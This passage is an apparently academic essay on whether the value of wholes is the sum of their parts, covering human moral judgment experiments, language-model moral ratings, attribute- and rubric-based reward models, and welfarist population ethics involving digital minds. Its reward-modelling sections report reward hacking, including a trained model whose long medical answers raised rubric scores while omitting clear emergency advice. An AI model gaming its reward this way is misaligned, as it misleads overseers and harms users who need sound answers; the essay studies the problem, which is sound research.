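The best recent evidence for simple addition comes from *Moral Bookkeeping* (Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers, 2023). The paper starts from a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. The programme harms the environment in one version and helps it in the other. People blame the chairman heavily for the harm but give him little praise for the help.

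Douven and colleagues thought simple addition could explain this. In the harmful version, people add blame for the outcome to blame for the indifference. In the helpful version, people add praise for the outcome to blame for the indifference, and the two partly cancel. To test the idea, the researchers wrote two similar stories, one about a mayor who builds a bridge and one about a president who builds a dam. Each story had versions that mentioned only the outcome, only the attitude, or both.

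The analysis covered 251 participants. Each saw three stories, one of each type, and rated the main character from −10 for maximal blame to 10 for maximal praise. Since nobody rated the same story twice, participants had less reason to match their answers to earlier ones. The table shows the average ratings, along with the sum and the mean of the two separate ratings.

| | Outcome only | Attitude only | Both, as people rated it | Sum of the parts | Average of the parts |
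|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −1.58 | −3.25 | −3.34 | −4.83 | −2.42 |
| Helpful | 5.34 | −3.25 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.05 |

Across all participants, the difference between the combined rating and the sum was small and not statistically significant. Douven and colleagues also calculated from a Bayes factor that the data were 7.8 times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference as under the hypothesis that there was one. The sum explained 52 per cent of the variation in combined ratings, and a model with separate weights for outcome and attitude explained 53 per cent. Outcome alone explained 42 per cent and attitude alone 49 per cent.

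These results show that both components matter, and about equally. They are weaker evidence that people add the components. In both rows of the table, the combined rating falls between the sum and the average. Pooled over the harmful and helpful versions, it is −0.89, which is closer to the average (−0.69) than to the sum (−1.38). Douven and colleagues didn't compare adding with averaging, so we can't tell from the Bayes factor which of the two people were doing.

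Causing harm as well as being indifferent lowered the rating by only 0.09 compared with indifference alone. If the two effects added, the drop would have been 1.58. The small drop looks more like Birnbaum's pattern, in which the worse element dominates.

An earlier version of the experiment, run as a pre-test, gave a similar result. Every participant rated both the components and the whole of the same story, and people tended to judge indifference alone more harshly than indifference together with the harmful decision. Douven and colleagues found this paradoxical, because two wrongs should deserve more blame than one. An averaging rule produces this pattern when the second wrong is milder than the first, although the pre-test's design may also have distorted the answers.

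All fifteen vignettes have nearly the same plot, in which a powerful man makes a profitable or useful decision with an unintended side effect. A rule that works for them might not work for a broken promise or a theft, as Douven and colleagues acknowledge. They also admit that the stories may not have been parallel enough, since people might think a president is entitled to put his own country first.

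Their results also suggest that accurate predictions of people's verdicts can still get the value wrong. Participants gave 5.34 points of praise to people who had caused a good side effect without knowing it was possible. Most philosophers think that praise requires a good intention, and Douven and colleagues suspect that the extra praise is a bias caused by good feelings about the outcome. If they are right, a system that learned these component verdicts and combined them perfectly would reproduce the bias in every new case.

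### Fifteen million choices about whom to save

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, collected about forty million decisions from people in over 200 countries, enough to search for unexpected interactions. Participants chose whether a car should stay in its lane and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups contained up to twenty kinds of character, such as a man, a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and some pedestrians were crossing illegally.

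Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. In their simplest model, each kind of character has a fixed value, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, and people are more likely to save the more valuable group when the gap in value is larger. A second version, with only 22 parameters, subtracts a penalty if saving a group requires the car to swerve, and another if its members are crossing illegally.

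The researchers compared this model with a neural network that had over three thousand parameters and no fixed rule for combining the characters. They tested both on decisions they had held back. With little data, the additive model did extremely well and the network did badly. The network improved with more data and eventually overtook the additive model, which hardly improved. So people's choices contain interactions that the additive model misses, but when only a small set of judgments was available, the model that assumed no interactions predicted better.

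Testing every combination of three features to find those interactions would have meant examining more than 11,000 terms. The usual alternative is to look at the cases where a model is most wrong, but in a large dataset these are often flukes. In the case where the additive model was most wrong, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and more than 99 per cent of 649 participants let it kill the people. The additive model had predicted the opposite. The network's prediction was close to the additive model's, even though the network was not built on the same assumptions, which suggests that the result was a fluke.

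Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network instead of with the raw data. Where the two disagreed, the simple model was probably missing something real. Adding features for the ways two groups can differ, such as age and sex, closed much of the gap. They also found three subtler effects, which they call criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in new preregistered experiments.

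Agrawal and colleagues' final model is interpretable, made of character values and a modest set of principles, which supports the view that values interact in only a few ways. But identifying those ways took millions of judgments about familiar characters. The strange verdict about the dog and cats looked suspicious only because there were many similar dilemmas to compare it with. If 649 people gave a surprising verdict on a society of copies, there would be no similar dilemmas, and nobody could tell whether the verdict was a discovery or a fluke.

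### How language models judge a person with two acts

Language models can each answer thousands of questions, which makes it easier to collect judgments of parts and wholes from the same judge. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first showed each model pairs of people, each described by one act, and asked which person was morally better. From about 1,700 choices per model, they rated each of 229 acts using the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains points by winning and gains more for beating a stronger opponent.

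They then paired 20 of the acts to make 160 profiles of people who had done both, and had each model make 1,200 choices between profiles. On average across the ten models, the sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in the profiles' ratings.

The profiles cross four levels of act, from an extreme wrong to an extreme virtue. Suppose we number the levels −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a judge rates each profile only by its worse act. The sum of the two levels would still explain 72 per cent of the variance in that judge's verdicts. The comparison is rough, because the models' ratings are noisy and this judge's would not be, but it confirms that the figure of 73 per cent can't show whether the models add.

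Cases where verdicts depart from the sum are more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared profiles that combine an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with profiles that contain two minor virtues. A person in the first group might have pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car and had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. A person in the second might have enforced a rule and given a spare sandwich to a homeless person. The summed ratings of the two groups were almost identical, at 2,119 and 2,120, so adding the ratings would rank the groups about equally. All ten models ranked the first group higher, by an average of 35 points.

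A lead of 35 Elo points corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons, so the effect is modest. It persisted through several checks, including when the researchers allowed a curved relation between the sum and the profile's rating, and when they replaced their labels for how extreme each act was with those of three human annotators. When one model rated a profile higher than its own sum predicted, other models tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.57.

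Profile ratings were also compressed, rising by an average of only 0.86 points for each extra point in the sum. Since the rating procedure could cause some compression, Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge that adds perfectly and corrected for the result. The slope rose to 0.89 but remained below 1 for every model.

These findings have two important limits. First, all 160 profiles use the same 20 acts, one for each combination of moral category and level, and the reported uncertainty doesn't cover what would happen with other acts. One of the "minor virtues" is volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, which many people would call extreme. The effect persisted, though, when the researchers excluded the acts that the annotators had placed at a different level. Second, every profile contains exactly two acts, so the experiment can't distinguish adding from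 averaging, which Hommers and Anderson did by leaving information out.

A small comparison suggests that people don't quite follow the models' rule. Twenty-five people judged ten pairs of profiles. On the five pairs where one profile had a much higher sum, 91 per cent of their choices matched the models' preference. On the other five, where one profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong and the other had two minor virtues, only 62 per cent did, and with so few people this is compatible with an even split. The ten models agreed with one another on all ten pairs. If people are divided about such cases, a system that extends human values by asking language models would replace the disagreement with one side's answer.

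### A test with something new

In all these studies, verdicts on the components predict much of the verdict on an ordinary combination, but the errors are systematic. Extreme or serious components get disproportionate weight, and extra information can weaken the effect of what is already there. As Kagan argued in describing the additive fallacy, a component's effect in one setting is an unreliable guide to its effect in another. Some of these patterns may carry over to new options. For example, the worse deed could dominate among copies as it does among humans.

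The participants in these studies already knew about stamps, lies and pedestrians, and most of the combinations they judged were ordinary too. The language models had presumably read about similar acts many times. The experiments therefore test whether a rule interpolates between familiar cases.

An experiment on novelty could use the design of *Multiattribute judgment* (Birnbaum 2021), in which people judged whether they would accept a new vaccine based on its price, risk and effectiveness. Participants saw the attributes alone, in pairs and all together, which allowed Birnbaum to reject both adding and averaging with constant weights in favour of a rule that gives the worst attribute extra weight.

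For societies, the three attributes could be enjoyment, friendship and whether the members are copies of one person. Each has two levels, so there are 26 descriptions, 6 with one attribute, 12 with two and 8 with all three. In nine of them, the members are copies. Researchers would fit each candidate rule to the other 17 and to the one that specifies only that the members are copies. They would publish each rule's predictions for the remaining eight, then have new participants judge those.

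This test needs a comparison, because the rules make errors even in familiar cases. The researchers should repeat the procedure with an ordinary attribute in place of copying, such as whether the members live in a city or in the country. If the rules predict the eight new descriptions as well as the eight ordinary ones, that would be the first direct evidence that people's rule for combining values extends to something unfamiliar. If the errors are much larger for copies, or if friendship makes a society of copies worse when it makes other societies better, that would count against the view that new options are combinations of familiar goods.

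The experiment would have to be fairly large. Ratings in the study by Douven and colleagues had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points on their 21-point scale. With a standard deviation of 6.5, estimating a description's average rating to within a standard error of half a point takes about 170 ratings. The 26 descriptions would need about 4,400 ratings, or some 730 people rating six each, and the comparison with city life would double that.

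Researchers should also ask the same people again a few weeks later, after they have had time to think or hear the opposing arguments. If their verdicts on copies change much more than their verdicts on city life, they don't yet have a settled view of copies for any rule to predict. Researchers would then learn little about organic wholes from a failed prediction, and a successful one might only show that people had applied a familiar rule because they had no other basis for judging.

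## Whether reward models built from attributes hold up on new responses

Developers of language models need to predict how people would judge responses, because a model in training generates far more of them than people can rate. Some developers use a reward model that learns one overall score from people's choices. Others use decomposition, scoring each response on named attributes and then combining the scores. Training then pushes the model toward the highest-scoring responses, so it also tests how well each method predicts people's judgments of responses unlike those they rated.

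### Learning one score from pairs

An ordinary reward model is usually a language model with an extra output, a score R for each response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, using this formula to turn the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to the response a person preferred and 2 to the other. It then assigns a probability of only 27 per cent to the person's choice. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the preferred response in this pair and thousands of others. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, so only differences between scores matter.

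People's choices between responses don't show why they preferred one. When two features usually occur together, a reward model may learn to reward the wrong one. For example, if the preferred responses tend to be longer, it may learn to reward length. A language model trained to score highly will then write longer and longer answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it gets worse as training moves responses further from the ones people compared.

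### Thirteen named attributes

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, tried to prevent this by choosing 13 attributes in advance, including factuality, readability, enough detail, bias and repetition. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5, scored every response on each attribute. They then used logistic regression to find the weighted sum of these scores that best predicted which response people preferred.

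In one example, someone asks what they can create with the Java programming language. One response is that Java is for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other is just "Robots". The first scores higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail and 2.26 on factuality. The weights on these attributes are 0.246, 0.235 and 0.187 respectively. The weighted differences on these three attributes add up to 0.83, which corresponds to a 70 per cent chance that people prefer the first response.

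Go and colleagues tested the method with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen response becomes more extreme, and any flaw in the reward model is more likely to determine the choice. Best-of-n sampling can substitute for training a language model on the reward, and it takes less compute.

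In one test, Go and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human judges and trained new reward models on its choices. They then compared each new model's scores for its winning responses with the original model's scores. The gap widened as n grew, but it was smaller for the attribute-based models and appeared later. In another test, they trained two reward models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. The two attribute-based models agreed much more closely about the winners than the two ordinary ones did, even when n was 256.

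Go and colleagues also had another language model, Claude 2, compare the best of 16 responses with one picked at random from the same 16. It preferred the winner at these rates:

| Reward model | Conversations with an assistant | StackExchange questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Ordinary reward model, based on Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

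The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same underlying model. Using attributes gives a large advantage on the conversations, but on the StackExchange questions the advantage is well within the margin of error. Go and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human judges for this test.

One of the 13 attributes is helpfulness, and people had chosen between the responses in both datasets mainly by how helpful they were. So the attribute-based model was partly combining a language model's overall judgment with its judgments of details. The attribute-based model also had only 14 weights to learn, including one for length, and its predictions stabilized after about 500 comparisons.

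Later work changed both the ratings and the rule for combining them. In the HelpSteer dataset, people rated responses on several attributes. ArmoRM, a reward model, weights its attributes differently depending on the prompt, so brevity can count for more in a summary than in a story. Within a single prompt, though, each attribute still contributes separately to the reward.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model that learns an overall score and attribute scores together. Its theory assumes that the two are positively correlated, since better responses tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary responses, but training on a reward can break the correlation.

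People don't have to write the list of attributes themselves. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find the features that best describe a set of texts. They report that reward models built on these features match or beat those built on the 13 attributes of Go and colleagues. By default, the method discards any feature that fewer than 5 per cent of the texts have. It can therefore fill gaps in a list of familiar features, but it would miss a feature that is absent from the data or very rare in it.

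### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have since taken up rubrics, which are lists of criteria that may be written for a single prompt. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a response meets each criterion. In the usual formula, the reward is a normalised weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Each s is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics have negative weights for things a response should avoid. The reward is additive, so meeting one criterion can make up for failing another.

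Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to saying when the baby needs emergency care and a weight of 1 to each of ten easy criteria, such as mentioning fluids or suggesting a thermometer, for a total of 15.

An alternative is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Here, the first group contains the emergency criterion and two easy ones about urgent symptoms. The second has four easy criteria about care at home, and the third has four about follow-up.

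| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Short: meets the whole first group and one criterion about home care | 8/15 = 0.53 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| Long: misses the emergency criterion and one about follow-up | 9/15 = 0.60 | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Longest: misses only the emergency criterion | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Under the weighted sum, both long answers score higher than the short one, although neither tells the parent when to go to hospital. With grouping, the short answer scores higher than the second answer but not the third, because the group scores are still added together. In people's moral judgments, good deeds only partly make up for a bad one, and they offset it less than they would in a weighted sum.

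### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions with a weighted-sum reward, then measured its answers on two sets of criteria. *Coverage* uses detailed criteria for each question, like those in training. *Appropriateness* uses physician-written criteria that were absent from training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

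Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers next changed how the reward combined the criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
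| Same criteria, in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The criteria are worded identically in the second, third and fourth rows, so the difference in appropriateness comes from the combining rule. Other changes had little effect on appropriateness. It was 27.1 after the maximum length was halved, which made answers 42 per cent shorter, and 25.3 with a different set of weights.

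The problem also appeared before any training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When they grouped the same criteria, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

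This is good evidence that a sum of separate criteria is a poor target for training, at least in medicine, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. A single verdict from the judge on the whole checklist worked as well as the best grouping, which a follower of Moore might have expected. Changing the rule recovered only about a third of the appropriateness lost in training, leaving all these variants far below the untrained model.

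Some of the remaining loss may come from adding up the groups, and some from what the criteria omit. In an earlier study of the same reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues attributed it to rubrics that omit important failures. Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap, since a criterion against burying the main advice would also have made the sum harder to exploit.

The effect also depended on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Language models did all the judging. Without a rubric, two of them preferred the untrained model's medical answers in about 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons. Both preferred the trained model's answers in dialogue and writing.

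### Qualities that decline as the total rises

A model's total reward can rise during training while its scores on some attributes fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained the same small model on rubrics for chat, science and medicine. They sorted the chat criteria into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total reward kept rising, but the communication style score stagnated and the conciseness score fell steadily.

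They give two reasons. First, dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the sum, so the model can raise its reward by improving on those and neglecting the rest. Second, a rubric for a single prompt covers only two to five dimensions, so the others don't affect the reward.

To deal with the first problem, Xia and colleagues compared several responses to the same prompt on each dimension, measuring how many standard deviations each response was above or below the group's average. They then averaged these results across dimensions with equal weights. Late in training, the model trained this way averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary sum and 61.8 for the untrained model. Averaging the raw scores instead gave 64.8, because dimensions whose scores varied widely dominated the average.

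For the second problem, they added an ordinary reward model that gives each response an overall score. Used alone, this model led to an average of 77.1 on Arena-Hard, almost ten points above the rubric alone. Adding the two rewards raised the average to 78.1. The best result, 79.6, came from first removing the part of the overall score that the rubric's dimensions could predict, so that the reward didn't count the same qualities twice.

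In 2023 the attribute-based model had beaten the ordinary one. The reversal is most likely due to the amount of data. Go and colleagues trained both types on the same modest set of comparisons, whereas Xia and colleagues used an existing reward model trained on a large collection of preferences. Similarly, in the Moral Machine study, a neural network overtook the additive model when there was more data. If this is right, a list of attributes is most useful when there are few judgments, as with new kinds of option, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the list is complete.

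### Equal weights without equal influence

The sum of the criterion scores can be wrong even when every criterion has the right weight. Many judges score each criterion by how confident they are that the response meets it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with a larger gain has more influence on the total.

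Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 6, 12 and 30, and unmet criteria score 0. A response that meets the first two scores 18, and one that meets only the third scores 30, so the second response ranks higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

Rescaling the scores so that every gain is equal can make a judge's rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct answers about which responses met which criteria. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, rescaling lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely in the right order from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Rescaling multiplies the scores for a criterion with a small gain by a large number, which also magnifies their random errors.

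Capping extreme scores at limits estimated from each group of responses worked better. In the example, a cap of 12 would give the first response 18 and the second 12. Capping raised Mistral-7B's figures to 77.2 and 16.1 per cent. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, they rose from 84.9 to 85.4 and from 37.0 to 42.1. Fan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with each type of reward. Its score on WritingBench, a test of writing, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with uncapped scores and to 52.2 with capped ones.

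The ranking tests define the right order by the number of criteria each response meets. This treats value as an equally weighted sum, so the tests measure only how well a judge's scores recover that sum. They show that a system can rank responses wrongly even if the additive rule is correct.

This would matter for a feature such as copying. A judge unsure what counts as a copy would give similar scores to societies with and without copies, so that criterion would have a small gain and little effect on the total, whatever weight the developers assigned to it.

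### Looking for the missing interactions

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a rare direct test of interactions between criteria in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, for example by voting for a story, accepting a scientific paper or approving a software change. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they used several automated methods to find criteria that predicted the judgments, and a language model scored the texts on those criteria. They then compared models given only these scores with a model also given the text.

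In one example, Reddit votes determine which short stories count as popular, and a model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen popular story above an unpopular one. Guessing would score 0.5. A model using eight criteria scored 0.607, and one using 144 scored 0.665. The researchers estimate that further criteria would add almost nothing. The model that read the stories scored 0.79, or about 0.73 after corrections for irrelevant clues.

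The gap could arise because the criteria interact, so Spangher and colleagues replaced the additive rule with several more flexible ones, including neural networks, decision trees and a model with a term for every pair of criteria. None predicted new cases noticeably better. They also tried to reproduce the text-reading model's scores from the criteria, but the reproduced scores correlated with the originals at only 0.56.

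For familiar texts, then, the main problem seems to be that the list of attributes is incomplete, not that the rule for combining them is wrong. The test may understate interactions between attributes, though, because the scores are noisy and multiplying two of them makes the noise worse. If 70 per cent of the variation in each of two unrelated scores is genuine, only about half of the variation in their product is (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

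Human annotators then examined texts that scored much higher with the text-reading model than with the criteria, to find what the list was missing. They often noticed clear writing or a twist. In about a fifth of the texts they found qualities that depend on comparison with other texts, most often novelty. They could name these qualities but had trouble describing them further. The data fit two explanations. A defender of familiar goods can say that clarity and novelty are familiar features that the criteria measured badly, and a follower of Moore can say that the text-reading model picks up the value of the whole.

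Spangher and colleagues also compared which texts the two kinds of model chose from the same set. When the models disagreed about citations of scientific papers, the one that read the text was right 4.4 times as often as the other. It did better in 13 of 16 tasks, though the difference was small in several of them.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied the related question of how reviewers combine their scores on separate criteria into an overall score. They prove that an additive rule can be about as bad as guessing for some preferences, and that adding interactions between criteria doesn't always help. Their alternative assumes only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the overall score.

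This is a worst-case result, and the difference was much smaller with real ratings. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, their method removed up to 69 per cent of a linear model's avoidable error, but this gain was modest compared with the random variation in the ratings. The assumption also rules out reversals, such as brevity improving a summary but spoiling a story.

Kitch and Shah also found that people who judge the parts the same way can judge the whole differently. They used reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, to estimate a shared rule for combining scores on soundness, presentation and contribution. Under a simplified model of the review process, nearly 16 per cent of paper decisions would change if every reviewer followed that rule. If reviewers differ this much in how they combine three familiar criteria, a reward model that applied a single rule to societies of copies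 would misrepresent many people's judgements, even if it fitted the average.

### Testing a reward model on something new

All these experiments use new responses of a familiar kind, such as another medical answer or short story. They show that scoring attributes can help when there are few comparisons, and that optimisation exposes failures when the attribute scores are simply added together or the list of attributes is incomplete. They give little information about combinations of attributes that never occurred in training.

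In image recognition, Camposampiero and colleagues withheld particular pairs of attributes from training and found that some pairs were much harder than others for most of their models. Average accuracy can therefore hide a few pairs on which a model fails badly. No comparable test of reward models seems to have been published.

A test on omitted combinations of attributes would be fairly easy to run. With five attributes that are each present or absent, there are 10 pairs of attributes and four combinations of levels for each pair, or 40 in total. Researchers could leave out the responses with one combination, train the reward model on the rest, check its predictions against people's choices about the omitted responses, and repeat this for the other 39. This takes little computation for a model like that of Go and colleagues, because the language model scores each response only once and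 only the weights have to be estimated again. The omitted combinations would still be ordinary ones, but the results would show how often interactions between attributes matter and whether they can be predicted.

A harder test would use an attribute that never varied in training. Researchers could train reward models on people's choices between descriptions of human societies, then test them on societies of copies. An attribute-based model would have no evidence about how much weight to give copying. The usual training methods, which favour small weights, would set that weight to 0, so the model would treat copying as irrelevant. A model that takes the whole description as input might do better, because its underlying language model was trained on writing about clones and copied minds. That result would show that the language model's training data already contained people's views on copies,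 not that anyone could calculate those views from views on human societies.

The last test would add a search for the best option. A language model could write 256 descriptions of societies of copies, and people would compare the one each reward model scores highest with one picked at random. Researchers would repeat this for human societies. A reward model might pick well among 4 descriptions and badly among 256, which would mean that its errors become serious only when a system searches through many options. With 100 judgments for each comparison, the standard error of the win rate would be at most 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

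Human judges would be essential here, because a language model judge might share the reward model's errors. But people would judge only what the descriptions mention. If the winning description leaves out the operator who can delete everyone, people might prefer that society for the same bad reason the reward model picked it.

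## Whether the value of a society reduces to the welfare of its members

We can divide a society into its members instead of into features such as enjoyment and friendship. People have far more practice at judging lives than at judging whole societies, so this division might help with digital minds. If the value of a society followed from how well each member's life went, nobody would have to judge the society itself.

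### Welfarism and separability

In 1979 the economist Amartya Sen used the word *welfarism* for the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. Two societies with the same list of welfare levels are then equally good, however else they differ. Suppose that in one society Ann has a welfare of 8 and Bob has 7 because the government taxed Ann to help Bob, and in another they have the same levels because Bob enjoys torturing Ann. A welfarist has to call these outcomes equally good, and Sen used a contrast of this kind to argue against welfarism.

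Welfarism does not specify how people's welfare combines to determine the value of a society. Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that economists often write value as some function of people's utilities, W(u₁, …, uₙ), of which the sum is a special case.

Separability across persons restricts the rule further by requiring that the ranking of outcomes for some people not depend on how unaffected people fare. This is preference independence with people in place of attributes. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state it for whole populations: X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y.

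According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), a separable ranking of populations is additive if it also compares every pair of populations, ignores who has which welfare level, ranks a population higher when anyone in it becomes better off, and has no sudden jumps. The value of a population is then f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ), where each w is one person's lifetime welfare. In total utilitarianism, f(w) = w. In critical-level utilitarianism, f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above c. In prioritarianism, f rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, so a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

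Suppose 100 humans each have a welfare of 10. If they instead shared their resources with 300 digital minds, each human would have a welfare of 2 and each digital mind a welfare of 14.

| Rule | Humans only | Humans and digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1,000 | **4,400** |
| Average welfare | 10 | **11** |
| Average minus 0.4 times the typical gap | **10** | 9.2 |

Bold marks the better society under each rule. The typical gap is the average difference in welfare between two members picked at random, which is 4.5 in the mixed society. If each digital mind had a welfare of 12 instead of 14, the mixed society would still have the higher total, at 3,800, but its average would fall to 9.5. People who agreed about the welfare of all 400 members could therefore disagree about which society was better.

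### How Harsanyi and Broome reach a sum

According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), utilitarians such as Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took it for granted that welfare should be added up, and the economist John Harsanyi was the first to argue for it compellingly. His 1955 theorem has three main premises. The first is that what is good for each person under risk fits expected utility theory, so a gamble's value for a person is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The second is that what is good overall also fits the theory. The third is that if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

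A pair of coin tosses, like those that tested additive utility for enjoyment and friendship, shows why these premises lead to a sum. In the first gamble, Ann and Bob both get a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In the second, Ann alone gets 1 on heads and Bob alone gets 1 on tails. Each of them has an expected utility of ½ either way, so the gambles must be equally good overall. If W is the overall value,

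½W(1,1) + ½W(0,0) = ½W(1,0) + ½W(0,1)

Setting W(0,0) at 0 gives W(1,1) = W(1,0) + W(0,1), which leaves no room for an interaction between Ann's utility and Bob's.

An egalitarian will reject the third premise, because the first gamble guarantees equality and the second guarantees inequality, so they aren't equally good even though nobody prefers either. The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Giving a prize to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, so on expected utility theory a coin toss between them is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

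In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) reports that Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it concerns welfare. Harsanyi's utilities represent how people rank gambles. If a certain welfare of 25 is as good for a person as an even chance of 0 or 100, their utility could be the square root of welfare, since 5 is the average of 0 and 10. Adding utilities then makes two people at 25 as good as one at 0 and one at 100, although the second pair has twice the total welfare.

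So the theorem may show that the value of a society is a sum over persons without showing that it is a sum of their welfare. Broome, in *General and Personal Good*, explains that the theorem ties the value of avoiding inequality to the value of avoiding risk, so that utilitarianism corresponds to risk neutrality and prioritarianism to risk avoidance. Anyone who accepts the theorem still has to work out how much risk to welfare matters, and the answer would be very important if a digital mind were capable of extreme bliss.

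Broome's own argument, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), uses a grid with a row for each person and a column for each way things might turn out. He argues that value is separable by row and by column, and a theorem in the same family as Gorman's then gives a sum. Inequality seems to be a counterexample to the separability of people, but Broome answers that inequality is bad because it is unfair to someone, and he counts the unfairness as a loss to that person. If Bob has 2 while Ann has 10, and the unfairness lowers his good by 1, his good is 1, which we can add to Ann's 10.

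If unfairness to a person counts as part of their welfare, the value of a society can still be the sum of its members' welfare, but we can no longer tell how good Bob's life is for him without looking at Ann's. To apply this view to digital minds, we would first have to decide whether it is unfair to a copy that it runs for a week while its original runs for a century.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed set of people. *Population ethics*, an introductory chapter, notes that utilitarians agree on summing welfare when the number of people is fixed but disagree when choices change that number. Copying software is one such choice.

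### Temkin on equality and whole outcomes

The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that how bad inequality is depends on comparisons between people's lives. In *Inequality* (1993), he asks how strong a complaint each worse-off person has, which depends on how far others are above them. He also denies that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for someone. Suppose everyone with a welfare level above 2 drops to 2 and nobody gains. Temkin thinks this is better in one respect, because equality has increased, though he doesn't claim it is better overall.

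In *Rethinking the Good* (2012) he questions an assumption behind every rule in the table, that each outcome has its own value, which we can compare with the values of others. He takes seriously the alternative that the considerations relevant to an outcome depend on which outcome we compare it to.

In a puzzle of Parfit's, population A has 10 people, each with a welfare of 10. A+ has the same people plus 10 more with a welfare of 4, and B has 20 people with a welfare of 8. In *Acts and Outcomes* (1996), Parfit claims that most of us would think B worse than A, and A+ not worse than A, since A+ only adds people whose lives are well worth living. But B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If B is better than A+ and worse than A, then A+ must be worse than A, which contradicts the second judgment.

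On Temkin's alternative, the inequality in A+ may not count against it in a comparison with A, where the extra people don't exist, but does count in a comparison with B, where someone could have shared things out. All three judgments can then be true. But "better than" is then not transitive, so no formula, additive or not, can assign the three outcomes values that give the right order. Many philosophers would rather give up one of the judgments. The question has practical importance for digital minds, since a world where humans live beside badly treated copies might not be worse than a world without copies, and yet be much worse than one that treats the copies well.

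### Goods that belong to a society

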